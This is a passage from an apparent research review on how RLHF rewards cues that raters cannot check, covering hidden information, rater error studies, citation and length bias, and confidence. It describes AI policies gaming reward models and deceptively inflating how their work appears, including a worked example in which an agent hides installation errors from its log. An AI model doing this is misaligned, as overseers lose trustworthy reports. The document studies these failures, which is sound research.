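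The rent-seeking experiments by Wang and colleagues look like a mixture of these cases. In one combination of policy and reward model, the share of the score gain with no matching gain in measured quality rose from 7% after 50 training steps to 39% after 600. Nearly all of the score gained after quality levelled off had no matching gain in quality. Quality then fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, and the researchers attribute the small size of this fall to the KL penalty. That fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that optimizing an incomplete objective is safe if the system holds the omitted attributes constant, although a KL penalty does this only crudely.

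Accuracy on 300 factual questions fell in every combination of policy and reward model, which the average does not show. With the reward model that favoured confident specifics, it fell from 41% to 35% for one policy and from 35% to 30% for the other. Neither policy left more questions unanswered than before, so extra caution doesn't explain the drop. With the other reward model, accuracy fell to 21% and 2%, largely because the policies stopped answering. The declines with the first reward model are modest, but they are absolute declines in a quality that the reward model could not detect.

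### When the rater sees only the log

In the models so far, the evaluation ignores the missing quality. Raters may instead care about it and try to infer it from what they can see, which is the case that Lang and colleagues analyse. Let G be the true value of what an AI agent did, and G_obs the value a rater expects after seeing only part of it. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise; the underestimation error is G − G_obs on the same terms. Ordinary RLHF takes the raters' judgements at face value, so with unlimited comparisons it favours the policy with the highest average G_obs. Two kinds of failure can follow, both relative to some reference policy:

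- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy increases the average overestimation error and looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces the average underestimation error but has a lower true value.

Neither definition refers to intentions. The main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Under that assumption, if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures relative to the truly optimal one. This follows because average G_obs minus average G equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly optimal one, so this difference is larger for it, which means it has more overestimation error, less underestimation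 error, or both.

In one example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit for graphics cards, with a 50% chance of success. Success adds 10 points, and failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error message. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried.

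In the other example, the agent has installed Python, worth 1 point, and can try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success adds 5 points and failure subtracts 1, again with even odds. The normal log shows only errors. A verbose log also shows success, but it subtracts 1 point for annoying the rater when the installation succeeds. If NumPy doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that it was installed.

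| Task | Policy | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA | Try, and show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 |
| CUDA | Try, and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** |
| NumPy | Stop after Python | 1 | 1.5 |
| NumPy | Try, with the normal log | **3** | 0.75 |
| NumPy | Try, with the verbose log | 2.5 | **2.5** |

In the CUDA case, training selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the work by 1.5 points on average. In the NumPy case, training selects the policy with the verbose log. This is overjustification, because the rater no longer underestimates the work but would have been better off with the normal log.

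More suspicion helps in the first case, because hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6. But suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will instead train it to attempt CUDA anyway and leave any errors visible, which has a true value of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. In the NumPy example, too much trust is the problem. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, the agent learns to stop after Python and gets credit for a package it never installed.

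The model optimistically assumes that raters calculate expected values correctly from their beliefs, but it may be too pessimistic overall because raters can learn a system's habits. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaves would judge it correctly on average without seeing anything. Experiments that hide information from evaluators can show how much of this applies to real language models.

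Overjustification also complicates the idea that cues increase without the quality they signal. Every line of the verbose log is true and gives the rater new information, though a rater who could inspect the installation directly would not need the extra lines. A long answer full of evidence of the model's work could likewise be a response to distrustful raters, without containing padding in the ordinary sense.

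## Which errors do raters miss, and what do they judge by instead?

The weak checker in the worked example accepts 40% of wrong answers, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. Real raters miss from a few percent of errors to nearly all of them, depending on the kind of error and what they can look up.

### Ten kinds of error

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. The workers marked whether each text was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic, badly formatted, factually wrong or self-contradictory, and whether it misrepresented the request, refused a reasonable request or overstepped a chatbot's role. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on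 any criteria they liked.

The error markers were told to look facts up in Wikipedia or Google. But they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair of texts, since they earned £0.60 per pair and their median pay was above £13 an hour. They agreed well on refusals (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is full agreement) but less well on factual errors (0.64).

To see which errors mattered for the overall score, the researchers fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that drops weak predictors. Six of the ten error types remained. Refusal lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The four dropped types occurred in under 1% of texts, so the regression can't show that raters are indifferent to errors such as harmful content. It also can't distinguish raters who overlooked a false statement from raters who noticed it and didn't mind.

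One check suggests that general impressions affect judgements of fact. Workers sometimes saw a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. They rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither type of error depends on the prompt.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in an assertive, cautious, complex or simple style. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each error type. The table excludes refusals.

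| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresentations, crowd | Misrepresentations, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |

Even if every error the crowd marked was real, these rates imply that it found only about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary texts and a tenth of those in assertive texts. The crowd marked cautious texts as wrong more often than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts.

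The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers combined the crowd's marks by majority, so an error that only one worker in four noticed is not counted. They also acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. The 300 examples cover five styles, or about 60 per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three texts. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is much too large for a few texts to explain.

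A third group of workers rated how assertive each text was. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. This doesn't show that an assertive tone raises scores, because good answers may simply sound assertive. The hidden instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious models refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and refusals lower scores more than any other error. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence about RLHF, since the models differ in many other ways.

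### Errors that get past better-equipped raters

More time and better access to sources do help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 475 Prolific workers judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The workers could search the web, and the researchers paid them by the hour and asked them to put quality before quantity. They judged about 25 sentences an hour. Individual workers agreed with specially trained fact-checkers' labels 75.1% of the time, and majority votes agreed with them 80.6% of the time.

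In a later round, individual raters' accuracy rose to 82.7%. The researchers attribute this to practice, but raters also took about twice as long, which may have contributed. An AI rater with a search tool reached 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human raters' majority vote. These figures combine missed errors with false alarms, so they aren't false positive rates.

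Raters can also miss errors when they have the source document, which is all they need to check a summary. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), expert annotators re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent. A language model proposed candidate errors, and the experts accepted or rejected them. They found factual inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, or about a quarter. This is different from the false positive rate, which is the share of faulty summaries that pass.

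Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted false ratings among an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts review them. The experts caught 44% of the false ratings and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They rarely revised their own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI's was wrong. A preference dataset would record only the rating, so it would not show an error that an expert noticed but did not act on.

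### AI judges

Researchers usually assess AI judges by how often they agree with human rankings. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that agreement doesn't show which errors a judge misses. It also cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer of the real errors in model responses than humans did. Those models are now old, as are the two open models that *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested as reviewers of scientific manuscripts. These two found only 12.1% of 145 verified errors, but 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify the contents. They could evidently detect some errors that they did not look for unprompted.

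Preference optimization mostly relies on side-by-side comparisons, which may make errors even harder to catch. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested models on answers to science questions, some with errors inserted. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its error reports that were right, was 0.67 when it judged one answer at a time and 0.53 when it compared two side by side. Picking one of the two at random would score about 0.5.

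Small AI judges seem to lean towards acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. An AI judge of legal answers leaned towards rejection in *Beyond Case Law* (2026). Of the answers it judged, 28% were wrong. It accepted only about 3% of these and rejected 15% of the correct ones. The human standard in that study came from two of the paper's authors, who had the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is full agreement) without needing specialised legal expertise. Raters with such materials can thus check some questions that seem to call for a lawyer.

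### Citations as a cue

Citations are a useful test of how raters judge, because a citation can be present without supporting the claim next to it. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who compared two search-equipped models on their own questions. They added response features to a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how strongly each was associated with winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a response one standard deviation ahead in citations would win about 55% of the time against an otherwise equal one.

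A language model then checked, in about 800 conversations, whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so users rewarded both almost equally. The data are correlational, and a response with many irrelevant citations may be better in other ways.

*SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers judging answers about scientific literature, by contrast, preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. After controlling for length and for how much of the content was unique to one response, it found that a response one standard deviation ahead in citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a response with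 more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

These raters differ from Search Arena's users in expertise and in the questions they ask, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to sources. But it fits the idea that raters give less credit for a cue simply being there when they can judge what it is supposed to indicate.

Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four AI judges that could not open the sources. All four favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did. The same lead in variety made a response 5 to 8 points more likely to win with the AI judges, against 1.8 points with the researchers. The AI judges differed over the number of citations, and one, a model trained for judging, penalised a higher number by 12.8 points. Content that only one response contained also swayed the AI judges much more than it swayed the researchers. Without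 the sources, a judge can see that a response contains an extra claim but has to rely on memory to decide whether it is true.

Studies like these test cues that researchers chose in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts features automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representations into parts that people can often interpret. Across seven preference datasets, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the predictable signal in raters' choices. The method also separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If the two responses in every pair support their claims with citations equally well, even careful annotators can't express a preference for better support.

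### Raters in distress

Raters' judgements may also vary with how they feel. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who annotate under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They plan an audit to test this but have no data on raters. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and they acknowledge that little is known about strain in preference ranking.

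Their argument that such an effect would not average out is sound. Suppose that 20% of judgements come from strained raters, who choose the validating response 15 percentage points more often. The overall preference for validating responses then shifts by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, however many raters take part. A reward model that fits this exactly gives validating responses an extra 0.12 of reward. At β = 0.25, that alone would raise the share of validating responses from 50% to 62% after training. The authors stress that their values are illustrative.

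Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative than they look. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material. Only AI companies and their contractors have the records needed to test this. The planned pilot would instead compare three versions of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. The pilot can show whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but not whether raters' states had any effect, particularly since GPT-4o judged the new comparisons used to train that model.

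If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the prediction that effects shrink when raters can check, because a distressed rater could still prefer validation even with every relevant fact on the screen.

### Errors that the reward model adds

So far the errors have been the rater's, but the policy trains on the reward model's scores, which can add errors of their own. Let v be what a feature is really worth, h the score that would exactly reproduce raters' choices, and m the score that the reward model gives. Then

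m = v + (h − v) + (m − h)

The first bracket is the rater's error, and the second is the reward model's. Measuring the second requires human judgments and reward model scores for the same pairs, ideally pairs that differ in only one feature.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add more of a feature, then rewrite the result to reduce it, and compared the two rewrites. Because both versions are rewrites, side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. The method doesn't isolate each feature perfectly. In their example of added length, a sentence on the benefits of exercise also gains new claims about cortisol and 30 minutes a day.

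For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Prolific workers, paid $15 an hour, judged four of the features and explained every choice in writing. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because it required knowledge of the field. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the researchers' on more than half of those pairs. For lists, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, whereas general-purpose models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of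 the time.

When little else differed between responses, most people rejected extra length and technical language, which is evidence against the simple view that raters fall for both. Raters may be able to partly check jargon in this setting, since a lay reader can tell that a plain explanation is easier to follow. The researchers also acknowledge that isolating a feature made it easier to notice than it would be in ordinary pairs.

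The training data may explain why the reward models favour jargon more than people do. All four were trained on the same preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one response contained jargon, that response was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists. In ordinary pairs, a technical answer may also be more thorough. A rater who chooses it for its content makes no mistake, but the choice still gives the reward model evidence in favour of jargon. The mistake occurs when the reward model attributes the choice to the jargon instead of the content.

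The size of this second error is uncertain. The people whose preferences formed the training data may have different tastes from the Prolific workers. The workers' judgments are also noisy, especially for length. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about one length pair in six, roughly what guessing would produce. Some of the overall 39.4% disagreement between reward models and human majorities must come from this noise.

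Retraining gives better evidence that part of the error comes from the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on up to 1,000 extra pairs per feature. In each pair, the response that raters had originally chosen was marked as better than a rewritten response with more of the feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, although the raters had no new way to check responses. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. The change for length was small enough to be due to chance.

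Giving raters the means to check may not shrink the effect as predicted. Better-informed raters reduce h − v, but the reward model can still assign reward to the wrong feature. A policy could therefore keep growing more verbose even after its raters stopped rewarding verbosity.

### When a cue is worth trusting

Relying on cues can be reasonable. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, complex texts contained fewer factual errors than simple ones by the researchers' count (18.6% against 25.0%), so a rater who took technical detail as a sign of accuracy would have been right slightly more often than not. In a small sample from Search Arena without ties, users' choices matched those of expert annotators 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. The less expert evaluators of answers about medicines missed many errors but nearly always preferred the same answer as the expert.

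Judging by a cue can even be more accurate than trying to check the answer. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones sound confident. The weak checker from the worked example is right 60% of the time. A rater who ignores the content and accepts only the answers that sound confident is right 70% of the time, and works much faster.

If the model is then trained on that second rater's verdicts, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and β = 0.25, each confident answer gets e^4 (about 55) times the weight of a hedged one. After training, 98% of answers sound confident, and the rater's trust in that cue has raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 69%.

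But training has also made confidence nearly useless as a cue for telling right answers from wrong ones. The rater used to accept 30% of wrong answers and now accepts 96% of them, because nearly all the remaining wrong answers sound confident. The rater's verdicts are still right 70% of the time, but accepting every answer unread would be almost as accurate. A second round of training with the same rater could hardly improve accuracy.

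The first-round gain also depends on training only selecting among answers the model already writes. If the model instead learns to give the same answers in a confident tone, the reward rises just as much, but accuracy stays at 50%.

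## Why do responses grow longer, and is length a case of the pattern?

A model can add words as easily as it can adopt a confident tone. In early studies of preference optimization, researchers reported that responses grew longer but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the measured improvement came from anything other than length.

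### How much of the gain is length?

"A Long Way to Go" trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human raters' comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack uses technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats upvotes as preferences. RLCD has no raters. Instead, a model was prompted to write a helpful and an unhelpful reply to the same message, and the helpful one counts as preferred.

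The researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Responses in a band have nearly the same length, so length explains almost none of the improvement within it. They averaged these improvements, giving more weight to bands with more responses, and divided by the total gain in reward. The result is the share of the gain that length doesn't explain. If 100-token and 200-token responses each score as they did before training, and the policy only writes more of the 200-token ones, this share is zero.

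They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest at a target length L. A panel simulated with OpenAI models then compared each policy's responses with the base policy's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, base policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, ordinary training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
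| Win rate, ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight base responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

This method attributes to length everything that comes with it, including useful content such as a kidney warning, so the 98% left over from WebGPT's 2% was not necessarily padding. The 2% estimate is also shaky because few WebGPT bands contained many responses from both before and after training. The share was 15% with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept lengths closer together. On Stack, the base policy's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain by writing more.

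The length-only reward nearly matched or slightly beat the learned reward models in all three settings. This reflects poorly on the reward models, but it doesn't prove that the judges simply liked long answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary policy, and won almost as often. The longest of eight base responses averaged 141 tokens but won less than half the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add description to get longer. Without the penalty, the length-only policy wrote more on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons. That fits the covariance rule, which implies that rewarding length also makes answers fuller if fuller answers in the base policy tend to be longer.

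### From a slight preference to a doubling

The preference for length in these datasets was mild. The longer response was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models' scores followed length much more closely. Among responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

The WebGPT data thus had the mildest preference for longer responses, but the reward model trained on it had the strongest correlation with length. It predicted raters' choices 61.5% of the time, only about six percentage points better than always picking the longer response. Its predictions were weak for most pairs, and its strong predictions tended to favor the longer response even when they were wrong. Much of the length bias therefore came from the reward model's errors rather than the raters'.

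Singhal and colleagues tested this by discarding preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, the new policy's responses averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary policy's in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the rebalanced reward model was right only 53% of the time, so it had learned little apart from length.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. They trained a small second model alongside the main one and added noise to its input, so that it could learn length but little meaning. They then discarded the second model and optimized only against the main one. One policy's responses grew by 14%, compared with 34% under an ordinary reward model, and human judges preferred it to the ordinarily trained policy in 57% of comparisons, counting ties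 as half. Two other policies' responses grew by less than 8% even with the ordinary reward model, so the amount of lengthening also depends on the starting policy.

DPO lengthens responses too. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained small models on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the data, preferred dialogue responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. But the trained models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data.

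A rough calculation suggests how such a small gap could have this effect. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores higher by a small amount z wins with probability of about 1/2 + z/4. If both responses in each pair come from the base policy, the average gap in a feature between chosen and rejected responses is then about Cov(g, r), and the covariance rule becomes

change in g ≈ (average of g in chosen − average of g in rejected) / β

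For the dialogue gap of 3.9 tokens, this approximation predicts 8 extra tokens at β = 0.5, 39 at β = 0.1 and 78 at β = 0.05, which would double the length. Park and colleagues used these three values and found that responses got longer as β fell. The approximation is crude when β is so small, and the researchers attribute the doubling to extrapolation beyond the lengths in the data. Still, a weak but consistent preference for length among raters is enough to produce a large change.

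Most of the extra length seems to have been unnecessary. When Park and colleagues penalised the policy slightly for each token, its responses stayed much closer in length to the base policy's, and the share of comparisons it won did not change significantly. GPT-4 judged the comparisons and tends to rate long answers higher, so its bias probably does not explain the result.

Some of the growth may come from the training algorithm rather than anyone's preferences. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, and reports that models trained with a corrected version wrote 10% to 40% less while performing better. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used a reward model trained to counteract length bias. DPO and a related method, which turn the reward model's scores into preferences, still showed a length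 trend, while two methods that used the scores directly did not.

### Rankings with length taken out

Length also affects comparisons of finished models. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic regression to these judgements, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

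The same GPT-4 Turbo model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction for length, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the benchmark's bias toward long answers. But the correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

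Leaderboards that use human votes now make similar corrections. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model behind a public leaderboard and found that length mattered most. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes that users cast during ordinary conversations. A response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The table gives the ranks of eight of the 13 models. Models share a rank when the data can't separate them.

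| Model | Rank without correction | Rank after correction for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |

The two Gemini models wrote long answers and lost the most. Users also tended to favour responses that took longer to load. The report suggests, while allowing for other explanations, that users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought. If they do, the wait is purely a cue, since it adds nothing to the answer.

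These corrections are statistical estimates, not results from experiments in which researchers varied the length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may accompany real quality, as when a model explains its reasoning. In that case, the correction would lower a model's score for something users were right to value. The correction also estimates which model would win if lengths were equal, whereas the hypothesis is about how people would vote if they could check the extra text.

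### Is length really uncheckable?

Length is easy to measure, but to check whether a longer response is justified, raters must judge whether the extra text is true, relevant and needed. Some of these judgements are harder than others. In the ibuprofen example, a layperson can probably tell that advice on stretching does not answer the question. It is harder to judge whether the user needs the explanation of how the drugs interact, because the rater has to know what the user already knows.

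Length therefore fits the pattern only partly, because raters can often spot repetition and digressions but struggle to judge plausible detail. If the hypothesis is right, responses should grow less where padding is easy to spot. None of the studies described here tests this directly by varying how easily raters can spot padding and then training policies on their choices, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

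DPO doubled the length of summaries, even though padding should be obvious in a summary. The extra text may not have been padding, since a longer summary can include more of the original post. When Shen and colleagues removed the KL penalty, summaries averaged 220 in length instead of 51, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured 76 deployed models on 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. Some ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and some for a one-line command. Others are too unclear to answer, such as a row of dots, and call only for a brief request to clarify. The score is the number of characters beyond a minimal sufficient reply. Here are the medians for some of OpenAI's models, in order of release:

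| Model | Single facts | One-line commands | Unclear inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63 | 616 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.5 | 395.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 21 | 272.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.5 | 21 | 190 |

In successive OpenAI models, excess text around commands rose steeply and then almost disappeared, while replies to unclear inputs got longer. This roughly fits the idea that padding persists where it is hard to tell what the user wanted. But OpenAI may have trained later models to be brief with code, and the benchmark includes no base policies. Other companies' models don't follow the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, added a median of 1,033 characters to one-line commands, where anyone could see that the extra text was unnecessary.

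Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier on these prompts (a correlation of 0.21), but a trend that weak could plausibly be due to chance. The newest models in the set are also about a year old now, so the benchmark gives little support to the idea that deployed models keep getting more verbose on simple questions.

AI judges may not penalize even obvious padding. In a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee, cited by Borisov and colleagues, the questions needed no calculation because the prompts already contained the answers. Models trained with RLHF calculated at length anyway, and GPT-4 tended to prefer long wrong answers to short correct ones.

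### Reward models that penalize length

Developers can also train reward models against verbosity. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested such models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they used a language model to produce a correct solution, a wrong solution and a much wordier version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the wordy ones 477. A reward model that scored only correctness would rate the correct solution above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct solution was the original or the wordy version.

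| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when it was the longer one. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, instead chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was wordy.

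A rewrite nearly three times as long has more room for new mistakes, which could justify part of the drop, but length itself probably explains most of it. When the researchers removed the direction in the AllenAI model's internal activations that separated verbose from concise solutions, the model's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56% to 76%, and its accuracy on concise ones barely changed.

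This reversal undermines any claim that preference optimization must make responses longer, and it fits the view that a feature raters cannot check moves in whichever direction the reward favours. But on a broader set of prompts, the newer reward models' scores still rose with length, with correlations of 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.37 for the AllenAI model, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues did not train policies, so their results don't show how optimization changes responses.

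Responses still readily grow longer in other recent experiments. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training with GRPO doubled the average response length of the open model Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8. The researchers report that this improvement was comparable to or better than that from ordinary training.

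Written scoring rubrics do not remove the problem either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which responses also grew longer under rubric-based training. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, and longer responses met more of those criteria. Meeting the criteria about what to leave out was not linked to length in this way. A rubric that mostly rewards inclusion therefore favours longer responses, even if each of its items can be checked.

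### When longer answers are better

Perhaps raters prefer longer answers because longer answers are often better. Borisov and colleagues cite an analysis by Hu and colleagues, who argue that long responses win mainly because they contain more information. This is a fair reason not to call all the added length padding, but a response can contain more information without being more accurate or useful.

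Correcting for length across all prompts can also introduce errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites results from Bu and colleagues on two methods of removing length bias from reward models. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure to others, such as a bias toward confident-sounding responses.

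The experiments that shortened responses without losing quality are the best evidence that much of the average increase in length is unnecessary. Balanced data on Stack, Shen and colleagues' separate length model, the per-token penalty in DPO and the rescaled reward in GRPO all produced shorter responses that judges liked about as much or more. Most of those judges were AI models, and users could have lost something they needed on some prompts even if the average score held up. Even so, these results are hard to explain if the extra length was mostly valuable.

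Users can also make length checkable by asking for a particular length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the expected length of an answer is ill-defined for many requests, and trains models to follow explicit limits.

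## Does training remove hedges and raise displayed confidence?

In the ibuprofen example, answer A sends the user to a pharmacist and answer B says yes without qualification. If raters reward answers like B, we would expect training to remove hedges and make models sound more certain.

Studies of this question measure three things that can change independently. Some count hedging words, such as "I think" or "possibly". Some record the confidence a model states when asked, such as 8 out of 10. Others measure calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches accuracy over many answers. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

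DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that reports 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but every reply reads "The answer is X", so a user who sees only the replies gets no warning about the 15 errors. Seeing the confidence figure wouldn't help the user identify the wrong answers, because it is 70% for all of them. Researchers measure how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

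### Warranted and evasive hedges

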